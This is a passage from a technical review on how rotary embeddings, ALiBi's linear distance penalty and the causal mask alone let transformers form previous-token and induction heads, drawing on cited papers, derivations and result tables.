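However, Barbero and colleagues found that removing the fastest rotations barely changed a model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). They trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models and, in one of them, stopped the fastest quarter of the pairs from rotating. Its perplexity on Wikipedia was 4.459, against 4.463 for ordinary RoPE. On a second dataset it was slightly worse, at 6.468 against 6.443. The fastest pair that still rotated would have turned by about 0.1 radians per token. For the same vector length,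 that gives the previous token a lead over its neighbors about 90 times smaller than the fastest pair in ordinary RoPE does. Such a model must make up for this with longer vectors, find the previous token in some other way, or need sharp previous-token heads less than one would think, but we can't tell which from the perplexities.

### How different tokens come to share a query

The construction requires a head's queries and keys to be the same for every token, whether "cat" or "therefore", even though the head computes them from the tokens. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how trained models come close to this.

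They studied Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts from LongBench V2, a collection of long-document tasks, and cut each prompt to 6,000 tokens. For every head, they averaged the attention weight at a given offset over all prompts and positions, excluding the first four positions because these attract unusually high attention. The average at offset 1 is the previous-token score. They called a head "slash-dominant" at an offset if its average there was at least 0.1.

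For Gemma they list 39 heads locked to offset 1, but only six to offset 2, two to offset 3 and one to offset 4. Although RoPE can express a peak at any distance, the trained heads mostly peak at the shortest ones. Ge and colleagues saw the same falloff in Qwen3-4B. The best head for offset 2 attended most to the token two positions back for 56% of queries, while the best head for offset 10 attended most to the token ten positions back for only 7%.

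A threshold of 0.1 is low, since a head can meet it while sending 90% of its attention elsewhere. Gemma's best previous-token head, L0H7, scored 0.904, but the second best scored only 0.364. L0H7 is almost certainly the head 8 that Barbero and colleagues describe, since one team numbers heads from zero and the other from one.

**Random tokens.** To test whether the pattern depends on the text, Cheng and colleagues gave each model 500 more prompts, each made of 6,000 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Most of the heads kept at least half of their score, and many scored higher than before. The table gives the two strongest previous-token heads in each model.

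| Model | Head | Score on real text | Score on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Gemma-7B | L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 |
| Llama3-8B | L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 |
| Llama3-8B | L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.904 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pattern is a property of the model and has little to do with what the tokens mean. This fits L0H7 well but only partly explains L19H13. That head's score doubles on nonsense, so it must respond to something in real text, probably words that draw its attention away from the previous token.

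**Nearly identical queries and keys.** If every token's query is a multiple of the same vector, the matrix of all the queries has rank one. The team measured how close each head comes to this with the share of the matrix's total squared size that lies along its main direction:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_\ell \sigma_\ell^2}$$

Here the $\sigma_\ell$ are the matrix's singular values, largest first. In L0H7, the share before rotation is 0.89 for queries and 0.94 for keys, compared with only 0.34 for the token vectors that go into the head. Two directions account for 95% of the queries, and two for 95% of the keys, while it takes 180 to account for 95% of the incoming vectors. The queries and keys also hardly vary in length.

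In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, tokens have similar queries and keys because their embeddings lie roughly on a cone, meaning that they all make about the same angle with a common axis. The query and key matrices pick out that axis and mostly ignore the rest, so each token contributes the part that it shares with all the others. Qwen2.5 adds a learned constant vector to every query and key, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the similarity in its first layer to the large size of these constants. The head's weight matrices are not the cause, since they need more than 100 directions themselves. Cheng and colleagues don't explain the similarity in later layers.

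When queries and keys are nearly constant, the logit depends almost entirely on the offset:

$$q_i \cdot R_{j-i}\,k_j \approx \sum_\ell A_\ell \cos\big(\theta_\ell (i-j) + \varphi_\ell\big)$$

The strengths $A_\ell$ and starting angles $\varphi_\ell$ are about the same for every pair of tokens. This gives the formula from the construction, with freer choices of strength and angle for each $\ell$. The formula fits many heads less exactly than it fits L0H7, because often only their queries or only their keys are close to rank one. In Qwen's L21H15, one direction has a share of 0.96 for the queries but only 0.71 for the keys, which need 33 directions to reach 95%. The keys of such a head still carry a fair amount of information about the token.

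To test which frequencies matter, the team then left six fast pairs unrotated and recomputed the attention. L0H7's score fell from 0.904 to 0.043, but it stayed at 0.902 when six medium or six slow pairs were unrotated instead. With the fast pairs unrotated, Llama's L14H26 fell from 0.516 to 0.077 and Qwen's L21H15 from 0.699 to 0.114. Leaving the other pairs unrotated again made little difference. Gemma's weaker heads are an exception. L19H13 dropped from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever group the team chose, so the test gives no evidence that this head depends on fast pairs in particular.

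### Gradient descent finds the head, given the right conditions

Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce a rotary previous-token head. Their model has two attention layers with one head each. Every prompt alternates inputs and answers, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, and ends with an input that has no answer. The answers are a linear function of the inputs, and the function changes from prompt to prompt. Each input is one of $K$ mutually perpendicular vectors, so the model can find an earlier copy of the last input and repeat the answer that followed it, which requires an induction circuit.

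The proof makes several assumptions. Every embedding contains the same constant vector, as on a cone, with the token's content in separate entries. The first layer's queries and keys use only the constant part, and the second layer's only the content. The pairs that hold content hardly rotate over the length of the prompt. Training adjusts only the query matrices, first in layer one and then in layer two. The last assumption is that the cosines of the remaining pairs add up to a spike:

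$$\left|\sum_s \cos(\theta_s x) - C_1\,\delta(x) - C_2\right| \le \epsilon$$

The function $\delta(x)$ is 1 at $x=0$ and 0 at every other whole number, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, the error $\epsilon$ is at most of order $C_1/N$.

Under these conditions, the first stage takes at most on the order of $KN\log N$ steps at a given learning rate. By then the first head puts at least $1-\epsilon_1$ of its attention on the previous token, with $\epsilon_1$ of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the second stage, the other head learns to attend to answers whose input matches the last input, and the prediction error becomes small. The trained circuit also works for linear functions outside the training distribution.

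The data determine the offset. Each answer comes directly after its input, so attending one token back reduces the loss. If each answer came three tokens after its input, the same proof would give a head that attends three tokens back. The theorem therefore shows that RoPE lets gradient descent find whichever fixed offset reduces the loss, but it does not show that RoPE favors an offset of 1.

By restricting the first layer to the constant part, the proof also assumes the shared queries and keys that a real model has to learn. The assumption of a spike is harder to accept. A set of $m$ evenly spaced frequencies can produce an exact spike, but only over about $2m$ offsets, or 128 tokens for a head with 64 pairs. The theorem also assumes that the prompt is much longer than the embedding is wide, and it is hard to see how both conditions can hold at once. In the plots for the three pretrained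 models, the most active frequencies do add up to a peak of roughly the right shape. Since no real model meets the theorem's conditions exactly, it is best read as an account of how training could find such a head.

### Copies of the peak far back in the text

A near-repeat like the one at offset 629 in the worked example is unavoidable. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, then for any tolerance, however small, infinitely many offsets have logits within that tolerance of the highest one. Adding frequencies moves the repeats farther away but cannot eliminate them. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Barbero and colleagues, because there the length of the text is limited before the vectors are chosen.

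The repeats show up in Qwen3-8B, where Du and colleagues averaged the attention of a first-layer previous-token head over 100 passages of 4,096 tokens from books. Most of the attention near the diagonal went to offset 1, but a considerable amount went to many larger offsets, which they call "ghosts". The ghosts disappeared when they cut off each pair's contribution after its first full turn. Making the same change to every head raised Qwen3-8B's average on HELMET, a set of long-text tests, from 35.7 to 40.0. It raised the averages of three other models by less and lowered Llama3.1-8B's from 38.2 to 35.2.

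Ghosts may also explain a puzzling finding by Cheng and colleagues. With a threshold of 0.001, they found heads in Llama and Qwen that favor offsets between 500 and 5,000. Some of these are themselves previous-token heads, although Cheng and colleagues treat them as long-range relatives of those heads. Llama's L1H16 and L1H18 favor both offset 1 and offset 3,827. Over the 3,826 tokens between these offsets, the fastest pair rotates to within half a radian of 609 full turns, as expected of a ghost.

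Ge and colleagues make the more basic objection that a head that only looks one token back is an inefficient way to do a simple job. Their own image and video model has no positional encoding and uses short convolutions to mix neighboring tokens directly. In arguing about efficiency, they take for granted that RoPE can do the job.

### Does RoPE make attention fade with distance?

A common explanation of RoPE's success is that it makes tokens attend less to each other the farther apart they are. This explanation goes back to Su and colleagues, who derived an upper limit on the size of the logit that tends to shrink with distance. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) gives the same limit and concludes that it strictly drives attention to decay.

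A falling upper bound doesn't imply a falling logit unless the logit is close to the bound, and *ID-Align* (2025) points out that this bound is not tight. Su and colleagues also plotted the logit for a query and key with every entry equal to one. These start out perfectly aligned, so rotation can only lower their logit. But rotation can raise the logit of a pair that starts out misaligned. For example, at 0.01 radians per token, a query and key that point in opposite directions contribute −1 at offset 0 and about +1 at offset 314.

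Barbero and colleagues show that for queries and keys drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the expected logit is zero at every distance. *ID-Align* cautions that trained queries and keys are probably nothing like this, since RoPE influences them during training. Proposition 3.1 is the stronger counterargument because it shows, without any assumption about averages, that a head can place its peak at any distance. Trained models don't show a steady decline with distance either. *HoPE* (2024) compared learned absolute vectors, RoPE and another relative encoding, and found that attention was generally U-shaped, high for nearby tokens and for those at the very start.

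*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows, however, that a query's preference for a similar key over a random one depends on the sum of $\cos(\Delta\theta_r)$ over all pairs, which tends to fall as the offset $\Delta$ grows. *CoPE* (2026) attributes this decline mainly to the slow pairs. The decline is a concern for the induction head, which has to recognize a matching token at any distance.

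A previous-token head must attend most strongly to the token one position back. RoPE produces this peak through the angle between query and key. Decay with distance alone could not produce it, because the current token would always get the most attention.

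## The case for a linear distance penalty (ALiBi)

ALiBi provides only decay with distance, but its supporters can argue that even this gives the circuit a useful start. The model has no position vectors to learn, and the penalty $m(i-j)$ for a given distance is the same at position 10 as at position 10,000. A head with slope 1/2 also favors nearby tokens before any training. While its content scores (the part of the logit that comes from queries and keys) are near zero, it gives the previous token 24% of its attention anywhere in a long text. A head with no encoding would initially give it 0.2% at position 500.

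### The penalty alone favors the current token

The figures in this and the next two subsections are derivations from the formula, not measurements. If all content scores are equal, the weight at offset $\Delta$ is proportional to $e^{-m\Delta}$. Far enough into a text, the weights form a geometric series:

$$a_\Delta = (1-e^{-m})\,e^{-m\Delta}$$

With slope 1/2, the current token gets 0.39, the previous token 0.24 and the one before that 0.14. The order is the same for any slope. The previous token's share, $e^{-m}(1-e^{-m})$, peaks at a quarter when the slope is about 0.69. Steeper slopes move weight to the current token, and shallower ones spread it over earlier tokens.

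### Removing the current token

Content scores can push the current token out of the way. Suppose the query and key matrices give a token a score of −5 with any copy of itself and 0 with every other token. With slope 1/2, the weights become:

| Offset | Equal content scores | Copies suppressed | Copies suppressed, previous token identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.39 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
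| 1 (previous token) | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The last column shows how this fails. In "the very very old", both copies of "very" have the same key in the first layer, so the head suppresses both and records "the" as the predecessor of the second "very". Content scores can't favor the first copy over the second, because the first copy's logit is always $m$ lower. GPT-2's sharpest previous-token head has trouble with repeated tokens for a similar reason.

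Stronger suppression doesn't sharpen the head much either. Some token always has the lowest content score, and when that token comes just before the current one, only the penalty favors it. In a long text, it then receives at most $1-e^{-m}$ of the attention, or 39% at slope 1/2. With RoPE or absolute vectors, a head can sharpen its peak by lengthening its queries and keys, but with ALiBi the positional advantage of offset 1 over offset 2 is fixed at $m$. The standard slopes are all below 1, so a single first-layer head cannot guarantee the previous token even 64% of its attention. A guarantee of 90% would take a slope of about 2.3.

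The circuit may not need such a sharp head. With equal content scores, the record at each position is a blend of 0.39 of the current token, 0.24 of the previous one, and smaller shares of earlier ones. The current token's embedding is also in the residual stream, so the induction head's key matrix can subtract 0.39 of it, leaving the previous token as the largest part. The induction head can then enlarge the difference by scaling up its keys. This works even for "very very", because the blend contains both copies and the subtraction removes only one. The subtraction is slightly off for the first ten or so tokens, where the shares are different. Two layers with standard slopes can therefore represent the circuit, even though the previous-token head also attends to other tokens.

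### What distance costs the induction head

Because ALiBi applies its penalty in every layer, the induction head pays it too. A match 1,000 tokens back loses 500 from its logit at slope 1/2, and about 3.9 at slope 1/256. The true cost at the shallow slope is a little smaller, because the penalty also weakens most of the competing keys. If a match lies $d$ tokens back, at the start of the text, and all other keys have equal content scores, it gets 90% of the weight when its content score leads theirs by

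$$md + \ln\left(9\,\frac{1-e^{-md}}{1-e^{-m}}\right)$$

| Slope | Lead needed at 100 tokens | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.8 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| 1/256 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 46.8 |
| 1/64 | 7.7 | 22.0 | 162.6 |
| 1/16 | 11.2 | 67.5 | 630.0 |
| 1/2 | 53.1 | 503.1 | 5,003.1 |

At 1,000 tokens, the head with the shallowest slope needs a lead only 2.5 larger than it would with no penalty, while a head with slope 1/2 is useless for matching at that distance. Only heads with shallow slopes can therefore match distant tokens. In a layer with 16 heads, just three have a penalty below 10 at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens the penalty is large even for the shallowest slope, so ALiBi may not be usable at every length for which it is defined.

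The penalty also makes the induction head attend more to recent copies. If B followed A 100 tokens ago and C followed A 1,000 tokens ago, a head with slope 1/256 gives B about 34 times as much weight as C. That could help when recent text predicts the next token better, but the ideal circuit weights copies equally at any distance.

Press and colleagues found signs of this limit themselves. ALiBi's perplexity stays low far beyond the training length. But when they gave every prediction a full window of context, a model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 17.98 with a 512-token window and 18.3 with a 3,072-token window. They concluded that ALiBi might not be using contexts longer than those it was trained on.

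### What trained models show

A search turned up no count of previous-token and induction heads at each slope in a trained ALiBi model, which would be the direct test. The closest measurements are in Schallon's *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026), which covers four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Between 31% and 44% of their heads put most of their attention on the first token. In the models with 16 heads per layer, these heads were concentrated among the last seven in each layer. Schallon blames steep penalties, but by the paper's formula the last seven heads have the shallowest slopes, from 1/32 down to 1/256. A head with a steep slope could hardly put most of its attention on the first token of a long text, because the penalty grows with distance.

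Schallon calls these heads collapsed. Some may instead be induction heads that attended to the first token because the prompt gave them nothing to match, as Elhage and colleagues' induction heads did. Schallon did not test the heads on repeated text. When Schallon reinitialized and retrained 147 heads in one model, the model's perplexity on varied prompts rose from 21.45 to 28.76. This could mean that some of the heads had been useful, but a version retrained on web text improved on other web text, so the change of training data may explain the rise.

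Indirect evidence also suggests that the mixture of slopes matters. In *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) trained small two-layer models with slopes from 1/4 to 1/256. Models with mixed slopes predicted human reading times better than models with a single slope, and the paper's analysis suggests that heads with different slopes track different grammatical relations. The study did not look for induction heads.

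Behavioral tests show more clearly that ALiBi models can copy over long distances. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) reports a passkey test on three pretrained models. The prompt gives a key twice after the words "The pass key is", continues with filler, and ends with the same four words, so an induction circuit could supply the answer. A harder test, known as a needle in a haystack, hides a code once in a real document. The scores below are accuracies averaged over distance, where 1 is perfect. All three models were trained with a context length of 2,048 tokens.

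| Model | Passkey, within training length | Passkey, beyond it | Needle, within training length | Needle, beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| MPT 7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

These models evidently have some way to match text across most of their training length. The scores don't show which heads do it.

### Why proofs assume a penalty like ALiBi's

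Several proofs about induction heads use this type of encoding because it makes the mathematics tractable. Position and content are separate terms in the logit, whereas RoPE multiplies them together. A proof can therefore set the content term to zero in the first layer and describe the whole previous-token head with one or a few numbers. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) expect their results to carry over to other added penalties, but say that extending them to RoPE may be difficult.

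Wang and colleagues modify standard ALiBi so that the mask excludes the current token, the previous token has no penalty, and the model learns the slope $p$. In a long text, the previous token then receives a share $1-e^{-p}$ of the attention, which approaches 1 as the slope grows. They prove that two layers with one head each, the second without a distance penalty, can approximate an ideal induction head on sequences of any length with an error of at most $C e^{-p}$, where $C$ is a constant.

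They also analyze training, on sequences of random numbers instead of words. The model has to output both the number two places before the last and the result of an ideal induction head. Training adjusts the first layer alone, then the second. In the first stage the slope grows without limit, which produces a perfect previous-token head. In the second, the model quickly learns the simple copying rule, makes almost no progress on induction for a long time, and then learns it suddenly. The time on this plateau is of the order

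$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,L\,\log(1/\sigma_0)}{w^2}$$

where $L$ is the sequence length, $\alpha$ the weight of the simple rule relative to induction, $\sigma_0$ the size of the initial weights, and $w$ the strength of the match in the target. The delay arises because matching depends on the product of two weights that both start out small, and because induction contributes little to the loss in long sequences. The previous-token head is already perfect by then, so this proof cannot explain a delay caused by the search for offset 1.

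In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) don't use a linear penalty. Each first-layer head instead learns a separate bias for every offset in a short window, ignores content, and cannot attend to the current token. In their data, each token depends on one or more earlier tokens, called its parents. They prove that training in three stages produces a generalized induction head. The feed-forward layer first selects the most informative offsets, then each first-layer head concentrates on one offset, and finally the second layer learns to match positions whose selected predecessors agree.

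The proof assumes that every head already strongly favors its own offset before training begins. For a window of two or more tokens, that offset must receive at least 98% of the head's attention. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the figure was about 91%. The theorem therefore shows how training sharpens heads that have already divided up the offsets, not how they come to do so. The assumption that heads ignore content is easier to defend, because when Chen and colleagues restored the query and key matrices and trained everything together, those matrices ended up close to zero in the first layer.

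These assumptions avoid most of the difficulty with real ALiBi. Both proofs exclude the current token, which is the strongest competitor under the standard penalty. If the slope in standard ALiBi grew without limit, the head would attend only to its own position. The standard slopes are fixed, and at slope 1/2 the factor $e^{-p}$ in the error bound is still 0.61. Press and colleagues tried trainable slopes, but these models did not do well on longer texts. Neither proof includes a distance penalty for the induction head. The proofs are good evidence that a *learned* preference for particular offsets is enough for the circuit, but weak evidence about ALiBi as language models use it.

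### Weights that round to zero

In August 2026, Schröder and colleagues reported a numerical problem with ALiBi. When a logit is too negative, its exponential in the softmax rounds to exactly zero. This happens below about −92 in bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, and −103 in 32-bit numbers. Because the penalty keeps growing with distance, every head has a distance beyond which its attention weights are zero. Numbers begin to lose precision at a slightly stricter limit of −87.3, which a head with content scores of zero reaches at 175 tokens for slope 1/2 and 22,358 for slope 1/256. For a token at position 2,048 in a model with 16 heads per layer, about 37% of the weights are past the limit.

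The problem affects every model with the standard penalty, including the BLOOM, Falcon-RW, Jais and BTLM families and Baichuan-13B. MPT's code limits the penalty, probably for another reason.

The rounding probably does little harm to a finished model. Software subtracts the largest logit before applying the softmax, so a weight becomes zero only if its true value is around $10^{-40}$ of the largest one, which is too small for an induction head to use. Schröder and colleagues suspect that the rounding causes harm during training, because an exact zero passes back no gradient and a steep head can then never learn to attend to more distant tokens. They did not test this.

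They did train models with 148 million parameters and several remedies, three times each, on sequences of 2,048 tokens:

| Encoding | Passkey, within training length | Passkey, beyond it | Needle, within training length | Needle, beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ALiBi | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Penalty limited to 87 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Logarithm of distance | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
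| No head blind before 2,048 tokens | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Limiting the penalty prevents it from causing zeros, but the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the penalty's steepness matters more than the rounding. Replacing distance with its logarithm greatly improved passkey test results on long texts but worsened needle test results, possibly because it also removes most of the built-in preference for nearby tokens. With equal content scores, the steepest head would give the previous token under 3% of its attention at the thousandth position, compared with 25% under the standard penalty.

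The last row fits the calculation for the induction head. Its slopes run only from about 1/23 to 1/47, so it has no heads steep enough to lose access to all but the nearest tokens, but also none as shallow as 1/256. Schröder and colleagues also conclude that the shallowest heads do the retrieving. They recommend limiting the penalty as a default for anyone who wants heads to favor nearby tokens and still be able to attend to distant ones, but none of their remedies beat standard ALiBi on both tests. On ordinary benchmarks the differences were small.

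## The case that the causal mask is enough

GPT-2's sharpest previous-token head gets part of its positional information from the causal mask, although the model also has a position vector for every token. Supporters of NoPE (no positional encoding) argue that the mask can supply all the order information a language model needs. If they are right, learned vectors, rotations and distance penalties might speed up learning or sharpen a head, but the model could work out the order without them.

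### Why one masked layer is not enough and two are

Without a mask, every token attends to the same keys and values. Swapping two input tokens swaps their output vectors and changes nothing else, because a weighted sum is the same in any order. Adding layers doesn't change this, since each layer receives the same vectors in a different order.

A mask breaks this symmetry, but one masked layer still can't tell the final B in A X B from the one in X A B. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) uses the sequences a b c and b a c to explain why a second layer can. The first position can attend only to itself, so its first-layer output comes from a in one sequence and from b in the other. The final c attends to that output in the second layer, so it receives different inputs in the two sequences.

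The difference is easy to calculate if every head spreads its attention evenly and passes on what it reads unchanged. In a b c, the first layer produces a, then the average of a and b, then the average of all three. The second layer averages those results, and the vector at c becomes

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(a + \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{a+b+c}{3}\right) = \frac{11}{18}\,a + \frac{5}{18}\,b + \frac{2}{18}\,c$$

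In b a c, the coefficients of a and b swap. The first token always has the largest coefficient, so the final vector now reflects the order.

A model can distinguish two token orders and still be unable to determine positions. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that if a sequence consists of one repeated token, a NoPE model produces the same output at every position. This happens because attention averages identical vectors, and the average is the same however many there are. A distinct BOS token at the start removes the problem.

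### Language models trained without an encoding

Irie traces the finding to *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019), which Irie co-wrote and which reported that deep language models performed best with no positional encoding at all. The result attracted little notice outside speech recognition. Most later papers instead cite Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained otherwise identical models on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, and compared their perplexities:

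| Encoding | 125M parameters, 1,024 tokens | 1.3B, 256 tokens | 1.3B, 1,024 tokens | 1.3B, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.15 | 14.98 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| Learned vectors | 22.04 | 14.94 | 13.05 | 12.72 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 21.49 | 14.84 | 12.93 | 12.62 |
| ALiBi | 19.94 | 14.65 | 12.51 | 12.06 |

At 1.3 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens, leaving out the learned position vectors raises perplexity by only 0.05. But NoPE has the highest perplexity in every column. Its gap with ALiBi shrinks from 2.21 to 0.59 as the model grows, and widens from 0.33 to 0.81 as the sequences get longer. On this evidence, the mask nearly replaces learned position vectors, but it doesn't replace ALiBi's built-in preference for nearby tokens. Perplexity also doesn't show whether any of these models has previous-token or induction heads.

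To see whether the NoPE model had learned positions, Haviv and colleagues trained a small network to predict each token's position from each layer's output. Early in the NoPE model, the predictions were no better than chance. Within four layers they were more accurate than for the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers they were about as accurate as for the model with learned position vectors. The predictions were more accurate near the start of a sequence.

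Such a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Haviv and colleagues therefore picked a random token, shuffled everything before it and measured the model's loss on that token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model depends on order, though not necessarily on the absolute positions that the probe recovered. But a loss of 11 is about what uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 would give ($\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$). Scrambled text seems to make the model's predictions no better than chance, so the size of the increase doesn't measure how much positional information helps the model on normal text.

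The best evidence that the causal mask is responsible comes from models without one. Masked language models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so they have no causal mask. When Haviv and colleagues trained such models on sequences of 128 tokens, perplexity was 147.18 without a positional encoding, compared with 4.06 with learned vectors, 4.07 with sinusoidal ones and 4.00 with ALiBi.

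An early conjecture was that the causal mask lets a model count the tokens before each position. Later work confirmed that the mask carries positional information and proposed specific mechanisms to replace the conjecture. It also raised doubts about whether trained models learn anything that should be called an encoding.

### From a start token to a position

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit construction for counting that reserves three entries in the residual stream. In the token embeddings, the first entry is 1 for every token, the second is 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token, and the third is 0.

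One head in the first layer builds its keys from the first entry alone, so all its keys are identical. At position $t$, the head therefore gives each of the $t$ visible tokens a weight of $1/t$. Its values come from the second entry, so only BOS contributes anything. The output is

$$o_t = \frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}$$

The head writes $1/t$ into the third entry. The feed-forward part of the same layer, which processes each position separately, then turns $1/t$ into $t$. Their Theorem 1 states that one masked layer can recover absolute position in this way.

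Theorem 2 shows that later layers can use these numbers to compare positions. A head puts $(1, -t)$ in its query at position $t$, and $(i, 1)$ in its key at position $i$. Together they add to the dot product

$$1 \cdot i + (-t) \cdot 1 = -(t-i)$$

The table works this out for the first five positions, with BOS at position 1.

| Position | Weight on each visible token | Head's output | After the feed-forward part | Term added for a query at position 5 |
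|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BOS) | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | −4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.20 | 5 | 0 |

The last column is ALiBi's penalty, built from the mask and a BOS token. Like ALiBi, it favors the current token over the previous one. If the terms enter the softmax unchanged and all content scores are equal, the query at position 5 places 64% of its attention on its own position and 23% on the previous token. The feed-forward part could write a different function of $t$, which would allow other patterns, but this doesn't show that a model can make one sharp enough to find the previous token.

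The construction also needs precise arithmetic, because neighboring outputs differ by $1/(t(t+1))$, which is 0.05 between positions 4 and 5 but only about 0.000001 at position 1,000. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) studies NoPE models with fixed precision on texts of any length. Each head then has only finitely many states for summarizing the preceding text. The paper proves that no such model, however deep or wide, can tell whether a count is even or odd, so none can reliably distinguish even positions from odd ones in texts of unlimited length. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which assumes exact arithmetic.

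Evenly spread attention is a realistic requirement, since Irie reports that the second layer of the 2019 models attended uniformly to the whole context. It is less clear whether training produces the rest of the construction. Kazemnejad and colleagues looked for signs of it by comparing attention patterns across models trained on SCAN, a dataset of commands to translate into sequences of actions. The NoPE model's patterns were closest to those of a model with T5's relative bias, which adds a learned number to the logit for each range of distances, and farthest from those of models with absolute vectors or RoPE.

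Kazemnejad and colleagues take this as a sign that NoPE models learn something like a relative encoding, although Haviv and colleagues' probes had pointed to absolute positions. The comparison is lenient because it scores each layer by its most similar pair of heads, one from each model, so a single matching pair is enough to make a whole layer look similar. T5's learned numbers can also be nearly equal across distances, so the matching heads may be ones that ignore distance.

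### Signals in an untrained model

The construction depends on carefully chosen weights, but the output of evenly spread attention contains some information about position even when the weights are random. Suppose the token vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and a head averages all the vectors up to and including each position. The average at position $t$ has length $1/\sqrt{t}$, so it shrinks along the sequence. The averages at positions $j < i$ share $j$ vectors, and their cosine similarity is $\sqrt{j/i}$.

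| Position | Length of the average | Cosine with the average at position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, base their account on the shrinking length. They analyze a GPT-style model with random, frozen weights. The initial logits are so small that attention is almost even, and the entries of the attention output at position $m$ have variance

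$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With the paper's settings of $d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the variance falls from about 0.094 at the first position to 0.00018 at the 512th. Normalizing the vectors doesn't erase this signal, because the residual stream also contains the token's own embedding, and the ratio of embedding to average still changes with position.

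Chi and colleagues fed random vectors to the frozen model and trained a probe on its outputs. The probe could recover positions, and was more accurate when the model had more layers. In a model trained on web text, the lowest layer still showed the predicted decline in variance, but higher layers deviated from it. The account also explains why masked language models fail without positional encoding. Without a causal mask, every position averages the same number of tokens, so the variance is the same everywhere. It also explains why late positions are hard to tell apart, since $1/m$ hardly changes once $m$ is large. However, the derivation assumes that all the tokens are different. Real text often repeats words, which would make the averages shrink more slowly.

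The second signal is similarity, which Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) propose as the better candidate in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*. They measure it with an adjacency score. For each position, they take pairs of positions up to and including that one and calculate how often the nearer of the two has the more similar vector. A perfect ordering scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

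The experiments used six-layer NoPE models trained on four tasks that depend on order: adding numbers, reversing digits, finding a digit's index, and working out how a list had been rearranged. Before training, the token embeddings scored about 0.5, and every later layer scored at least 0.97. When the initial weights were ten times larger, the scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.73. This fits the explanation, because large weights make attention uneven from the start.

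Zuo and colleagues also scored how well the variance alone ordered the positions. Averaged over the four tasks, the trained models scored as follows:

| Signal | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Variance | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Variance is less dependable after the first layer. On the reversal task, it drops to 0.61 in layer 2 and 0.53 in layer 5, which is close to random. But on the index task, variance beats similarity in every layer except the second, a pattern the averages hide.

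In a second test, Zuo and colleagues trained probes to predict position from the variance, from the whole vector, or from its cosine with the vector at the last position. The cosine worked best in almost every layer. But it had an advantage because all the sequences had the same length, which made the last position a fixed reference point, and a head in the middle of a text can't attend to the end. Zuo and colleagues conclude that probably neither signal explains how their models solve these tasks perfectly.

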